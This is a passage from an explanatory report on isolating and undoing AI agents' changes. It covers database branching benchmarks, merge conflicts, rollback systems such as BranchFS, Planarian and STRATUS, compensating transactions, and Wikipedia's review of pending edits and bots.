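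The researchers tested Neon, Xata, TigerData, two features built into Postgres, and a Postgres-compatible version of Dolt. They gave each system two hours for each of the five workloads, and none completed them all. The table shows the two systems that got furthest overall.

| Workload | What the scripts do | Planned steps | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Change tables for a new feature and test it | 100 | 25 | All |
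| Failure reproduction | Replay old transactions to find the one that caused a fault | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Try different repairs and compare them | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Explore sequences of decisions, returning to promising ones | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | Play out 1,000 possible futures | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

The two products failed for opposite reasons. Neon gives every branch its own computing power, which keeps queries fast but makes branches slow to start. Creating a branch took up to 25 times as long as on Dolt, and switching to one took up to 1,500 times as long. Neon also allowed only 20 active branches, although DAP Lab, the Columbia University group behind the benchmark, notes that Neon calls this a soft limit.

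Dolt runs all its branches on one server, so creating one adds almost no overhead. Its reads slowed down as branches and changes accumulated, and in the worst case, reading a range of rows took about 4,000 times as long as on Neon. Dolt was faster at fetching single rows, partly because it ran on the researchers' own machine while Neon's results had to travel over a network.

The built-in Postgres features completed the failure reproduction and simulation workloads, in which the script discards each branch immediately. They couldn't support the workloads that keep several branches open. TigerData completed only failure reproduction. Xata completed none of the workloads, partly because its staff disabled the researchers' access during the tests.

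The tests date from March 2026, and some of the results are out of date. In June, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) described work on two slow kinds of query. In September, Gou and colleagues ran the simulation with 1,000 agents on their own system in 400 seconds, while Dolt hadn't finished after two hours. Their system also ran the other four workloads 8 to 19 times as fast as Dolt. However, they used only 100 steps for each of those four, a tenth as many as in the original tree search, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

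Few companies need a thousand branches yet. DAP Lab says that today's agents don't fully stress these databases, and a limit of 20 active branches would be enough for a small business with three agents. BranchBench also assumes that nobody else uses the database during the test, so it measures how quickly agents can explore, but not whether their changes can be merged into a production database that has changed in the meantime.

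### Promoting one stock correction

A hypothetical shop's database lists 10 kettles. An agent working on a branch finds an unrecorded delivery of two and corrects the count to 12. Meanwhile, customers buy three kettles, which lowers the count in production to 7. The correct count is now 9.

If the shop replaces production with the branch, the number becomes 12 and the shop may sell three kettles that it doesn't have. If the orders are in the same database, the three new orders disappear as well, although the customers have paid.

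Neon supports this kind of replacement, and Longoria (2025) describes the steps in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*. The operator saves a snapshot of production as a precaution, saves another of the development branch, and restores the development snapshot over production. Longoria warns that production data written after the first snapshot will be lost. In the kettle example, the loss starts earlier, because the branch has received no sales since the agent began work. Neon keeps the old production data as a backup branch, so the shop could find the three orders and enter them again. Replacement is safe when nobody writes to production between the branch's creation and the restore, as on a website whose editors make every change in a preview.

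The shop can instead replay the change by running the agent's command again on production, where the stock is 7. The result depends on how the agent wrote the command. "Set stock to 12" gives 12 again, while "add 2 to stock" gives 9. If a fault makes the script run twice, the addition gives 11, whereas setting the number twice does no further harm. The agent could also write "set stock to 12 if it is still 10". This command changes nothing because the stock is no longer 10, so the agent has to check the current stock again.

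Adding 2 is right here only because of why the agent made the correction. If an employee had counted 12 kettles on the shelf after the three sales, 12 would be correct. The two numbers on the branch would be the same in either case, so whoever writes the script has to know the reason for the correction.

Replaying is the usual method for changes to a database's structure. Databricks tells users to test a script on a branch and then run it on production. Adding a column usually works the same way even if production has gained new rows since the branch was created, so the test on the branch remains informative.

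The remaining method is to merge row by row. Dolt compares three versions of the kettle row: the common ancestor with 10, production with 7 and the branch with 12. If only one side had changed the number, Dolt would take that side's value. Both changed it, so Dolt reports a conflict. According to DoltHub's *Conflicts*, the user can keep either side's value or enter a new one.

| Method | Resulting stock |
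|---|---|
| Replace production with the branch | 12 |
| Replay "set stock to 12" | 12 |
| Replay "add 2 to stock" | 9 |
| Merge and keep production's value | 7 |
| Merge and take the branch's value | 12 |
| Merge and have someone work out the value | 9 |

The three versions are enough to calculate the answer, 10 − 3 + 2 = 9. But software can do this only if someone has specified that changes to this column should be added together. Doing the same with a price would be wrong. If an agent raised a price from €100 to €110 while a manager cut it to €95, the result would be €105, which nobody chose. DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020) explains that Dolt stores all three versions of a conflicting row, so the shop could write its own script to merge the stock column.

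Longoria argues that there is no safe way to merge two databases that have diverged. The kettle example partly supports this, because both of Dolt's automatic choices give the wrong number. But the merge at least stops at the row that needs a decision, whereas a replacement would have lost the sales without warning. The merge can also combine thousands of other rows that only one side changed.

Merge conflicts also depend on the size of the unit being compared. Gou and colleagues explain that lakeFS compares files, so two branches that change different rows of the same table can still conflict, and the user then keeps one branch's version of the file. If the shop kept the agent's version, it could also lose its records of that day's toaster sales.

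The shop could avoid the kettle conflict by recording each stock movement in its own row and calculating the total when needed. The agent would add a row for +2, production would add rows for the three sales, and a merge would keep them all. The rows need randomly generated identifiers, though. If the agent and production both number their next row 501, the merge will report a conflict between two unrelated movements.

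### Wrong merges without a conflict

Merging by cell reduces conflicts. In DoltHub's example, one branch corrects Vermont's population and another corrects its capital. The changes are in the same row but different columns, so Dolt keeps both.

The same rule can combine two sensible corrections into a mistake. Suppose the shop lists a box of six kettles at €150 but gives the pack size as one. The agent corrects the pack size to six. Meanwhile, a manager who thinks €150 is too much for one kettle cuts the price to €25. The merged row offers six kettles for €25. The system that Gou and colleagues built treats any two different edits to one row as a conflict, so it would have stopped this merge, but it would also have stopped the one in the Vermont example.

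Gou and colleagues point out that even changes to separate rows may together break a rule that neither breaks alone. If the shop may reserve at most 10 kettles across its two stores, and each store has 4 reserved, the agent can raise one store to 6 while a manager raises the other to 6. Each version totals 10, but the merged one totals 12.

Dolt catches some of these problems. If the agent deletes a product that nobody has ordered, and a customer orders it before the merge, the merged data will contain an order for a missing product. If the tables declare the link between orders and products, Dolt won't save the merged version until someone repairs it. For rules that aren't declared in the database, the shop needs tests that run on the merged data, just as GitHub's merge queue tests code after combining it.

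### Write, audit, publish

Teams that manage data lakes often use a pattern called write-audit-publish. A program writes new data to an isolated branch, checks it there, and publishes it only if the checks pass. Ang and colleagues describe support for this pattern in Apache Iceberg, an open format for data lake tables.

Bauplan, which builds on Iceberg, applies the pattern to a whole pipeline, a series of programs that each build a table from earlier ones. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, list what happens when someone starts a run:

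1. Bauplan creates a temporary branch from the target branch.
2. The pipeline writes its tables to the temporary branch.
3. Bauplan runs the tests there.
4. If nothing fails, Bauplan merges the temporary branch into the target and deletes it.

Suppose the shop's nightly pipeline builds tables of orders, revenue and staff commissions, in that order. If it wrote straight to production and failed after the first table, managers would see tonight's orders beside yesterday's revenue. Each table would be valid, so nothing would look broken. With the temporary branch, managers see either three new tables or three old ones. Bauplan keeps the failed branch so someone can find the fault.

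A person can also optionally review an agent's branch before the merge. A code sample in *GitLake* (2026), by Sheng, Wang and colleagues, merges a branch as soon as the run succeeds and the checks pass. The researchers expect human review to become the bottleneck, as it may for agents' pull requests.

They also report that Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, that 95% of branches take no more than about 80 milliseconds to create, and that about ten in 100,000 attempted merges conflict. Conflicts are rare because programs generate the tables, so one arises only when two people or agents change the same code at once. A shop's live stock table changes with every sale, so it could have far more conflicts.

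To look for faults in the design, the team described it in Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model for sequences of steps that break a rule. The model contains commits, branches and pipeline runs, and assumes that writing a single table always works. Alloy found a way to get half-finished work into production. In terms of the shop's pipeline, it goes like this:

1. The nightly run writes the orders table and then fails, which leaves its temporary branch open.
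2. An agent with a different task starts a new branch from that one.
3. The agent completes its own task and merges its branch into production.
4. The merge also brings in the new orders table, without the revenue and commissions that belong with it.

Bauplan could prevent this by hiding failed branches, as Postgres hides the work of failed transactions. But an agent that has repaired the revenue program could save time by continuing from the finished orders table in a failed branch. Both papers leave open whether to hide these branches. Another option might be to let agents start from a failed branch but block them from merging their work until every table in the original pipeline is complete. The fault is possible under the rules the model describes, but neither paper reports a case among customers.

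### Personal data in the copy

A branch keeps an agent's writes away from production but doesn't limit what the agent can read. Netlify, a web hosting company, gives every agent run its own branch with a copy of the production data, which makes tests realistic. If new code deletes every article instead of one, the developer can see the mistake and reset the branch. But the agent can also read any customer records in the database. It might copy an address into a log or send it to an outside service, and deleting the branch would not undo either.

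Neon's branches also contain the parent's data by default, but Neon says that when a production database holds personal data, "branching it directly is not an option". A company can avoid copying personal data by starting with an empty database. According to Neon's comparison, its competitor Supabase does this for branches created through its GitHub integration, then fills them from a file of sample records. Invented records protect customers, but they cover only the cases their writer thought of.

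Branches can also keep data that the company meant to delete. If a customer asks the shop to erase their details, deleting them from production still leaves copies on every existing branch. An expiry date limits how long those copies last, but Neon's *Data anonymization* says that branches created through its API have no expiry date by default. In Ang and colleagues' tests, Dolt kept the full history of branches even after they were deleted.

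Masking replaces personal details with invented ones. On Neon, the user creates a branch, chooses which columns to mask and starts a tool that rewrites them. The tool masks only the chosen columns, so a phone number typed into a delivery note stays there unless the user also masks the notes. Masking also uses extra storage, because the branch can no longer share the rewritten pages with its parent.

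Neon warns that if a team masks an ordinary branch itself and later resets it, the real data comes back and the team has to mask it again. Neon's managed masked branches can't be reset, so a team that wants newer data has to create and mask another branch.

Databricks instead has branches inherit the masking rules and access limits set on production. Sadalage and Hartman recommend this because agents create branches too quickly for anyone to configure each one. But they say inheritance doesn't yet cover every type of rule, so a company should check what an agent can see.

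How much masking weakens a test depends on the task. It doesn't affect the kettle correction, which uses no personal data. But an agent looking for customers who registered twice may find none if the masking tool has given each record a different random email address. Masking may also replace a surname that is too long for the invoice template with a short one, so that the fault first appears in production. It can also create faults that production doesn't have. Neon warns that masking doesn't fully enforce the database's rules, so two customers could receive the same invented address where the database requires unique ones.

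A company can get some of this realism back by testing twice. The agent works on a masked branch, and a separate program then tests the finished change on an unmasked branch that the agent can't read. The program must keep customer details out of its error messages, or the agent will see them.

Masking also limits how the shop can move the agent's changes into production. Replacing production with a masked branch would overwrite every real name with an invented one. A row-by-row merge would do the same in every row that hadn't changed in production since the branch was created, because masked values look the same as deliberate edits. The shop could still rerun the agent's command on production to add 2 to the stock.

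## Research systems that branch or undo an agent's whole environment

A database branch isolates an agent's changes to tables, but the agent may also install packages, edit settings, start servers and call outside services. These parts depend on one another, so restoring only one can leave a combination that doesn't work. Several research groups have built systems that save and restore more of an agent's environment together. These systems can now do this quickly for the agent's own machine, but for services that other companies run, they can at best send a second request that offsets the first.

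### Parts that have to match

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that inspects a database from a running Python program and then tries different table layouts. The program keeps a description of the tables in memory, so if the agent branches only the database, Python keeps using the old description. If it branches only the program, both copies write to the same database, and one experiment's changes affect the other. A correct branch has to include everything the live session depends on, such as open files, changed tables and terminal settings.

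Coding tools have a similar gap. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, point out that Claude Code takes snapshots of individual files but cannot capture changes made by terminal commands, such as package installations. If the agent upgrades a package, edits the code to suit it and then reverts the edits, the old code has to run with the new version of the package.

The mismatch can also extend to another company's computers. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. Rolling back the agent's machine removes the report but leaves the corrected records in place.

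### Fork, Explore, Commit

Wang and Zheng designed their system for an agent that tries several solutions in parallel and keeps one. They set six requirements:

1. Each attempt has its own view of the files and running programs.
2. A successful attempt takes effect all at once, and the competing attempts become invalid.
3. An attempt can start further attempts of its own.
4. The system captures every change to the files, including installed packages and build products.
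5. Creating a branch takes less than a millisecond, needs no administrator rights and works on different file systems.
6. When an attempt ends, the system stops every program it started. Until then, attempts cannot interfere with each other's programs.

BranchFS, which handles the files, has been built. A proposed Linux command, `branch()`, would handle the running programs, but it is still a design.

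If the travel company's booking page crashed and an agent tried three fixes, BranchFS would create three branches of the project directory and make the original read-only. Like a database branch, each stores only what changes and shares the rest with the original. BranchFS copies a whole file when the agent first edits it. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS records a marker so that the original doesn't reappear.

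The agent then edits and tests the three branches separately. The second fix passes its tests first, so the agent commits it. BranchFS applies the deletions, copies the changed files into the original directory and raises a version counter. The other two branches started from the earlier version, so BranchFS no longer accepts them.

The sibling attempts have to become invalid because their tests ran against code that has now changed. If the first fix passed a minute later and BranchFS committed it too, it could overwrite part of the second fix. Even if the two fixes touched different files, nobody would have tested them together, which is how the double tax got through in the GitHub example. When the agent discards a failed attempt, its siblings stay valid because the original hasn't changed.

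Making the original read-only also keeps it from changing while the agent works on its copy, as it did in the kettle example when customers kept buying. This suits a project directory that only the agent uses, but not a shop, which has to keep selling while the agent works.

The first fix to pass the tests may not be the best one, and if the tests are weak, it may not fix the problem. A Python library that accompanies BranchFS can instead run all the candidates and commit the one with the highest score. BranchFS cannot combine the good parts of two branches.

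In Wang and Zheng's measurements, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the directory held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes took about as long, and committing 1 MB took 2.1 milliseconds. BranchFS read a large file at 19% of the normal speed, or 82% in a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unmodified files. Wang and Zheng consider this fast enough because an agent typically waits between 0.1 and 10 seconds for each model reply. They measured the file operations on a single computer and did not test whether agents solved more tasks or did less damage.

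The effects of an agent's actions can still escape a branch. If a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) gives a full path outside the branch, BranchFS leads the agent to the real file. Ordinary Linux process groups can stop a losing attempt's test server, but a program can leave its group and keep running, which is one reason Wang and Zheng propose `branch()`. Neither BranchFS nor `branch()` can contain messages sent over the network. They suggest holding these messages until an attempt commits and discarding them if it fails, but leave this for future work.

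### Saving running programs and the terminal

DAPLab, the Columbia group behind *Agentic Data Environments*, describes an agent debugging a web application. The agent has installed packages, started two servers, logged in to a staging service and reproduced the bug in a browser. It now has three fixes to try. With a copy of only the files, it would have to restart the servers, log in and reproduce the bug before trying each fix.

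Ang and colleagues built a prototype called Chkpt that can save the contents of memory as well as files. It saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for two existing tools used together: Podman, which runs programs in isolated containers, and CRIU, which saves running programs. Saving only the files took 66 milliseconds regardless of their size. Ang and colleagues call these results preliminary. They would use a database's own branches where it has them and save everything else at the operating-system level.

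DAPLab has also released two open-source tools, StateFork and Waypoint. StateFork gives an agent the same commands for saving and restoring its environment, whichever underlying system carries them out. Waypoint is one such system. It saves the environment's files, running programs and terminal session.

The group at first underestimated how important the terminal is. Later commands rely on earlier ones that changed directory, activated a Python environment or set a variable such as `MODE=debug`. If a restored session has lost that variable, the next test may give a different result for no reason the agent can see, and the agent may reject a good fix.

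DAPLab compared several ways of saving state on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do through a terminal. Running the agent 20 times from a clean start and taking the best attempt solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. A search algorithm that returned to promising intermediate states reached the same level in under ten minutes when it used Waypoint, and later exceeded it. With Docker, which saved only files, the same algorithm did about as well as the 20 fresh attempts. It did worse with Podman and CRIU, which also saved memory but were slower and lost the terminal session.

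Saving more state therefore didn't help when an important part was still missing. But DAPLab tested its own product, and the comparison measures completed tasks. Returning to a good intermediate state may help an agent solve more problems without making it less likely to harm something outside the saved environment.

Restricting an agent can make its environment easier to save. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, forbids programs that keep running in the background, so everything that lasts from one step to the next is on disk and copying the files is enough. The web-application agent couldn't work under that rule because it needs its servers running.

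It is also hard to prove that a restored environment behaves exactly like the original. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that restores browser sessions and compares observations and task results from before and after the restoration. The system closes the old network connections so that each copy can open its own. According to the paper, these checks do not prove that the two states are equivalent, and they cannot guarantee the same future behaviour when external services are involved.

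### Planarian and remote services

Waypoint doesn't restore remote services, although DAPLab is working on this with a partner company. Ang and colleagues propose that remote services let agents return to earlier versions of their data, or that developers imitate the services by replaying old responses. Planarian instead tries to undo changes on the real services.

It sends every change to a remote service through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service. If the agent asks to delete 40 old bookings from a database, the proxy adds commands that save the 40 rows first and record which rows the request affected. The database saves and deletes the rows as one unit, so it can't delete them without keeping copies. The proxy also logs what is needed to reverse each request.

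To save a state, Planarian blocks new requests and waits for running ones to finish. It freezes the agent's programs, saves their memory and files, and records the current position in the log. To return to that state, it undoes the remote changes logged since then, in reverse order, and then restores the local machine. If the proxy cannot reverse a request, it rejects the request before the service receives it.

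The prototype supports only SQL, the language for querying and changing databases. Every other kind of service would need its own rules for reversing requests, and many services, such as email servers, have no request that would undo an earlier one.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. Say the agent raises the kettle count from 10 to 12, and customers then buy three, leaving 9. Undoing the agent's correction should give 7. If the proxy restores the saved row, the count returns to 10, which leaves out the three sales.

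When an agent makes parallel attempts, two copies of its machine can have separate files, but both would write to the same remote database. Planarian therefore blocks the new copy from any service that can undo changes but not branch, and allows access to services that can branch, such as Neon and Dolt.

After a rollback, the agent's conversation still describes files and records that no longer exist. Planarian leaves the conversation intact and adds a note about the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. The agent can then avoid both repeating a failed approach and relying on files that have disappeared.

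Guo and colleagues let an agent return to saved points in computer games. It scored 15 times as high as an agent without snapshots in Mario, and 1.4 times as high in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. This comparison overstates the benefit of rollback. A version that saved states but couldn't return to them also beat the agent without snapshots, probably because saving changed the timing of the games.

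Other experiments measured how much time saving and restoring added. Planarian added about 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for ordinary full snapshots. It added 3% on 50 tasks that changed a remote database. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in these tests, so the results show that frequent saving adds little time, but not how often it would rescue an agent from a real mistake.

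| System | What it can restore | Treatment of remote services | One measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Files | None yet; proposes holding messages until commit | About 0.3 milliseconds to create a branch |
| Chkpt | Files and memory | Proposes versioned services or imitations | 1.46 seconds to save 1 GB of memory and files |
| Waypoint | Files, running programs and the terminal | None yet | Matched 20 fresh attempts in under ten minutes |
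| Planarian | Files, running programs and supported database changes | Reverses SQL requests and rejects those it can't reverse | 3% more time on database tasks |

### STRATUS: repairing a live system

A copy is less useful when production is already broken, because the fault may not appear in the copy. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services directly and undo any attempt that makes matters worse. Two agents detect and diagnose the fault, with read-only access to the system. A third makes repairs, and a fourth reverses them.

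STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state and its score. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the result if the score is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes the whole attempt.

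The score may rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a bad software version raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the score returns to 15.

Chen and colleagues call their safety condition transactional no-regression. It requires the score μ to satisfy μ(*s*) ≤ μ(*s*₀) for every state *s* between attempts, where *s*₀ is the state in which STRATUS first detected the fault. The condition holds at the start, and each attempt preserves it because an attempt that STRATUS keeps does not raise the score, and one that it undoes restores the previous state.

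The proof relies on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- Undoing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each attempt has a limited number of commands.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot undo, or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues built it for services that run on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines and keeps adjusting them to match a written description. To undo a change, STRATUS restores the earlier description. They acknowledge that restoring the description doesn't cover every change to an application's own data or every interaction with outside systems, and that their rules for catching destructive commands may miss some.

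The first assumption covers only STRATUS's own agents. A human engineer working on the same outage could change the system during an attempt, and the undo might then erase the engineer's repair.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the state of the system between attempts, and customers use the service during them. In the example of the bad software version, customers would experience the failures behind a score of 30 until STRATUS finished undoing it. The score also omits harm that triggers no alert. If a repair restored an old price list and every server stayed healthy, the score would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change.

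### How well STRATUS repairs faults

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab, where the next best agent repaired 6. In ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), compared with a 9.2% success rate for the benchmark's own agent.

The researchers also tested STRATUS with parts removed. With only one attempt per problem, it repaired 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab failures. When it could try again but not undo the previous attempt, it repaired 3. With undo, it repaired 9, though 13 problems are a small sample. The extra attempts also took time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under 4 for the next best agent, which matters to customers waiting for a service to return.

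The ITBench result is weaker evidence. In eight problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting failed components, because the simulated faults did not survive a restart. A wrong setting or a damaged disk would remain after a restart. *Incident-Arena* (2026) explains that ITBench counts a failure as repaired when its alert clears, and AIOpsLab does so when every service is running, so neither requires proof that the original fault is gone.

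*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 90 problems. It checks both that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy. The researchers, several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, ran each agent three times per problem, first in a quiet environment and then with unrelated disturbances such as brief network delays.

| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet environment | Repaired, with disturbances |
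|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's top result to its ability to undo and retry. The agent often repaired faults that it had misdiagnosed, averaging 3.8 attempts in those cases and 1.9 when the diagnosis was right. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, did almost as well in the quiet environment with the same model, and much better with disturbances. The two agents differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of undoing, but it suggests that a strong model can repair many faults without STRATUS's machinery.

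These success rates don't measure the damage done by failed repairs, which the no-regression rule is meant to limit. An agent that repairs 76% of faults and makes the other 24% much worse may be a poor choice for a live payment system. To compare the agents on safety, researchers would need to report how severe the fault was before and after each unsuccessful attempt.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, finds that the evidence so far for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than real deployments.

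### Actions that a system cannot take back

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described the limits of undoing long before anyone applied it to AI agents. It covers transactions, which are groups of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace, and divides actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing a temporary file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone and must be if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps, cannot be undone.

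A system can still postpone a real action. *The Transaction Concept*, a set of Virginia Tech lecture slides on the paper, gives the rule that real actions should be deferred until the transaction commits. Railway similarly waits before deleting a volume, so the customer can change their mind until the real deletion happens.

Gray writes that once a transaction has committed, only another transaction can change its effects. He calls this a compensating transaction and compares it to bookkeeping, where accountants leave a wrong entry in the books and add a correcting one. If an employer has underpaid someone, for example, it pays the missing amount. The employee ends up with the right total but has still spent some time without the money.

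*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the output commit problem, which arises when a result leaves a system that may later crash. A cash machine, for example, can crash after paying out €50 and restart from a state saved before the payment. The customer has the money, but the machine has lost its record of the withdrawal. Before sending any output, a system must therefore make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that output, and this work causes a delay.

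Elnozahy and colleagues write about crashes, but people often want to roll back an agent because it made a bad choice. Saving the state before an agent sends an email preserves a record of the email, but the email may still be wrong. Rolling the agent back to an earlier point can also recreate the cash machine's problem. The restored files have no record of the email, so the agent may send it again unless something outside the rollback, such as Planarian's log, shows that it was sent.

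In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for database jobs that take too long to run as a single transaction. A saga divides the job into short transactions that take effect immediately, and pairs them with compensating actions. If the first three steps succeed and the fourth fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Planarian's reversed log follows the same order. Other people may have seen or used a saga's intermediate results before the system compensates for them, so the process is meant to reach an acceptable final state, which may differ from the original.

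### A hotel booking, a card payment and an email

At the travel company, a client asks for three nights at a hotel, which cost €321 with tax. The agent has to reserve the room, charge the client's card and email a confirmation. If it sends the email first and the hotel turns out to be full, the client may set off for a room that doesn't exist. A safer order leaves the actions that are hardest to take back until the end:

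1. The agent saves a pending booking in the company's own database.
2. It asks the hotel to hold the room for an hour.
3. It asks the card company to reserve €321 without taking the money.
4. It confirms the room.
5. It takes the payment.
6. It sends the email.

This order works only if the hotel offers temporary holds and the card company can reserve money before taking it. The table shows what the travel company can do at different points.

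| Action | What it can delay | What it can reverse | What it can only offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the booking record | Publishing the record from a branch | A wrong record, by restoring the old data | Decisions that staff made from the wrong record |
| Reserving the room | Confirmation, by asking for a hold first | An unconfirmed hold | A confirmed booking, by cancelling and perhaps paying a fee |
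| Charging the card | Taking the money, by reserving it first | An uncollected reservation | A completed payment, with a refund |
| Sending the email | The whole message, by keeping it in a queue | A message still in the queue | A sent message, with a correction |

If the card company declines the card at step 3, the agent releases the room and deletes the pending booking. The client loses nothing, though another customer may have found the hotel full during that hour. If the hotel refuses to confirm at step 4, the agent also has to release the €321.

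If step 6 fails, however, the agent should keep the booking and try the email again later. The client has a room and has paid for it, so cancelling everything because the email server is down would do more harm than the fault itself.

The most awkward failure is a missing reply. The agent requests the payment at step 5 and gets no reply for a minute. The payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and only the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, it may charge the client €642. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from interrupted tasks, includes a method that checks the current state before any retry. If the action has already happened, the agent doesn't repeat it. If the agent can't check, it stops rather than risk a duplicate. Here, it should look up the payment with the card company or ask a person to do so.

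None of the environment systems would make this booking fully reversible. BranchFS and Waypoint could restore the agent's draft files but not cancel the room. Planarian could restore the company's own booking record if the agent changed it through the SQL proxy. It would need new rules for the hotel and the card company, and it would have to either reject the email or let it through with no way to undo it.

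Parallel branches could multiply the damage. If the agent explores three hotels in three branches and makes a real booking in each, committing one branch discards the files in the other two but leaves the client with three rooms. The agent should use the branches only to compare prices and availability, and book after choosing a hotel.

Wang and Zheng suggest holding every outgoing message until a branch commits. This would prevent the extra bookings, but the agent needs some replies before it can continue. For example, it can't put the hotel's confirmation number in the email until the hotel has received the booking request. A queue therefore works better for the email, which needs no reply, than for the reservation.

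All of these measures begin only after someone or something detects a failure. If the agent books the wrong week, the hotel still confirms the booking, the payment still succeeds and the email still arrives, so nothing triggers a rollback. The client might notice the mistake when reading the email, and the company can then cancel the room, refund the €321 and send a correction. If the hotel's deadline for free cancellation has passed, somebody also has to pay the fee. Showing the client the dates and price before step 4 would add a short delay but catch the mistake while the company can still release both the room and the money.

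## Wikipedia: holding edits for review before readers see them

If the travel company emails a client the wrong dates, it can only send a correction. Wikipedia has the same problem with its articles. It keeps every version, so editors can undo a false edit, but people may already have read and repeated it. Some language editions therefore hold edits from less trusted contributors until a volunteer approves them. Researchers have measured what changed when 17 editions began doing this.

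### Which version readers see

Wikipedia can hold edits for review using Flagged Revisions, software that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, developed with its German chapter. German Wikipedia began using it in 2008. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) explains that readers see the latest approved version while newer edits wait in a queue. A reviewer can approve an edit, correct it first or restore the previous version. According to *Wikimania 2008*, Geiger's (2008) notes from a talk about the launch, an edit needs only one approval. Because nobody votes on an edit, the community has to choose trustworthy reviewers.

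Suppose German Wikipedia's article on the travel company's city still gives the old tourist tax of 5%, and someone without an account changes it to 7%. Other readers keep seeing 5% until a reviewer approves the correction. If a trusted user had made the same change, the software would have published it immediately. On German Wikipedia, users qualify as trusted once their account has at least 300 edits and 30 comments, and people without accounts never qualify.

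On English Wikipedia, most edits go live immediately. Administrators can apply pending-changes protection, which holds some edits for review before readers see them, to articles with persistent vandalism, copyright violations or false claims about living people. According to Wikipedia's help page *Help:Pending changes*, administrators shouldn't use it as a precaution or on articles that people edit very often. If an article already has an edit waiting for review, even a typo fix by an experienced editor who isn't a reviewer has to wait too.

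English Wikipedia's editors tried holding edits for review in 2010, stopped in 2011 and resumed in December 2012. In 2016, they rejected a proposal to extend the practice to all articles but agreed that automated filters could send suspicious edits to reviewers. Nobody finished the technical work for those filters, and the plan was dormant by late 2017.

Reviewers look for vandalism, libel, obvious copyright violations and similar problems. Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes calls this a quick check, and reviewers take no responsibility for whether an edit is correct. If someone changed the tourist tax to 6%, a reviewer might look for a source, but could accept the edit without finding one if it didn't look like vandalism.

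### How a bot gets permission to edit

Automated editing programs, or bots, go through a different process on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's bot policy, in its May 2024 version, requires approval for each task, because bots can edit much faster than people and each of their edits gets less scrutiny. The usual steps are:

1. The operator can test the bot with a small number of edits on sandbox pages, which exist for practice.
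2. The operator describes the task to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, and shows that the community wants it done.
3. A member of the group usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. The group approves the task, extends the trial or refuses.

The group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks. During a trial, the bot has to edit slowly enough for people to review its work. Afterwards, it can normally make up to 20 edits a minute, and the list of recent changes hides them by default. People therefore watch the bot most closely during the trial.

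A trial can miss rare mistakes. A bot that makes mistakes in almost 6% of its edits still has about a one in twenty chance of completing a 50-edit trial without an error. If it then edited 10,000 articles, it could damage nearly 600.

Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and some read a page where other editors can switch them off. These controls work only if the bot's program responds to them. An administrator can also block the bot's account, which works regardless of the program. The operator remains responsible for repairing any damage the bot causes.

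Wikipedia's bot policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. This includes spelling corrections, because a bot might "correct" a deliberate misspelling in a quotation. A bot that creates pages in bulk may win approval more easily if it puts them in a separate area, much like a scratch branch, and people read each page before moving it to the public encyclopedia.

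### What changed in 17 language editions

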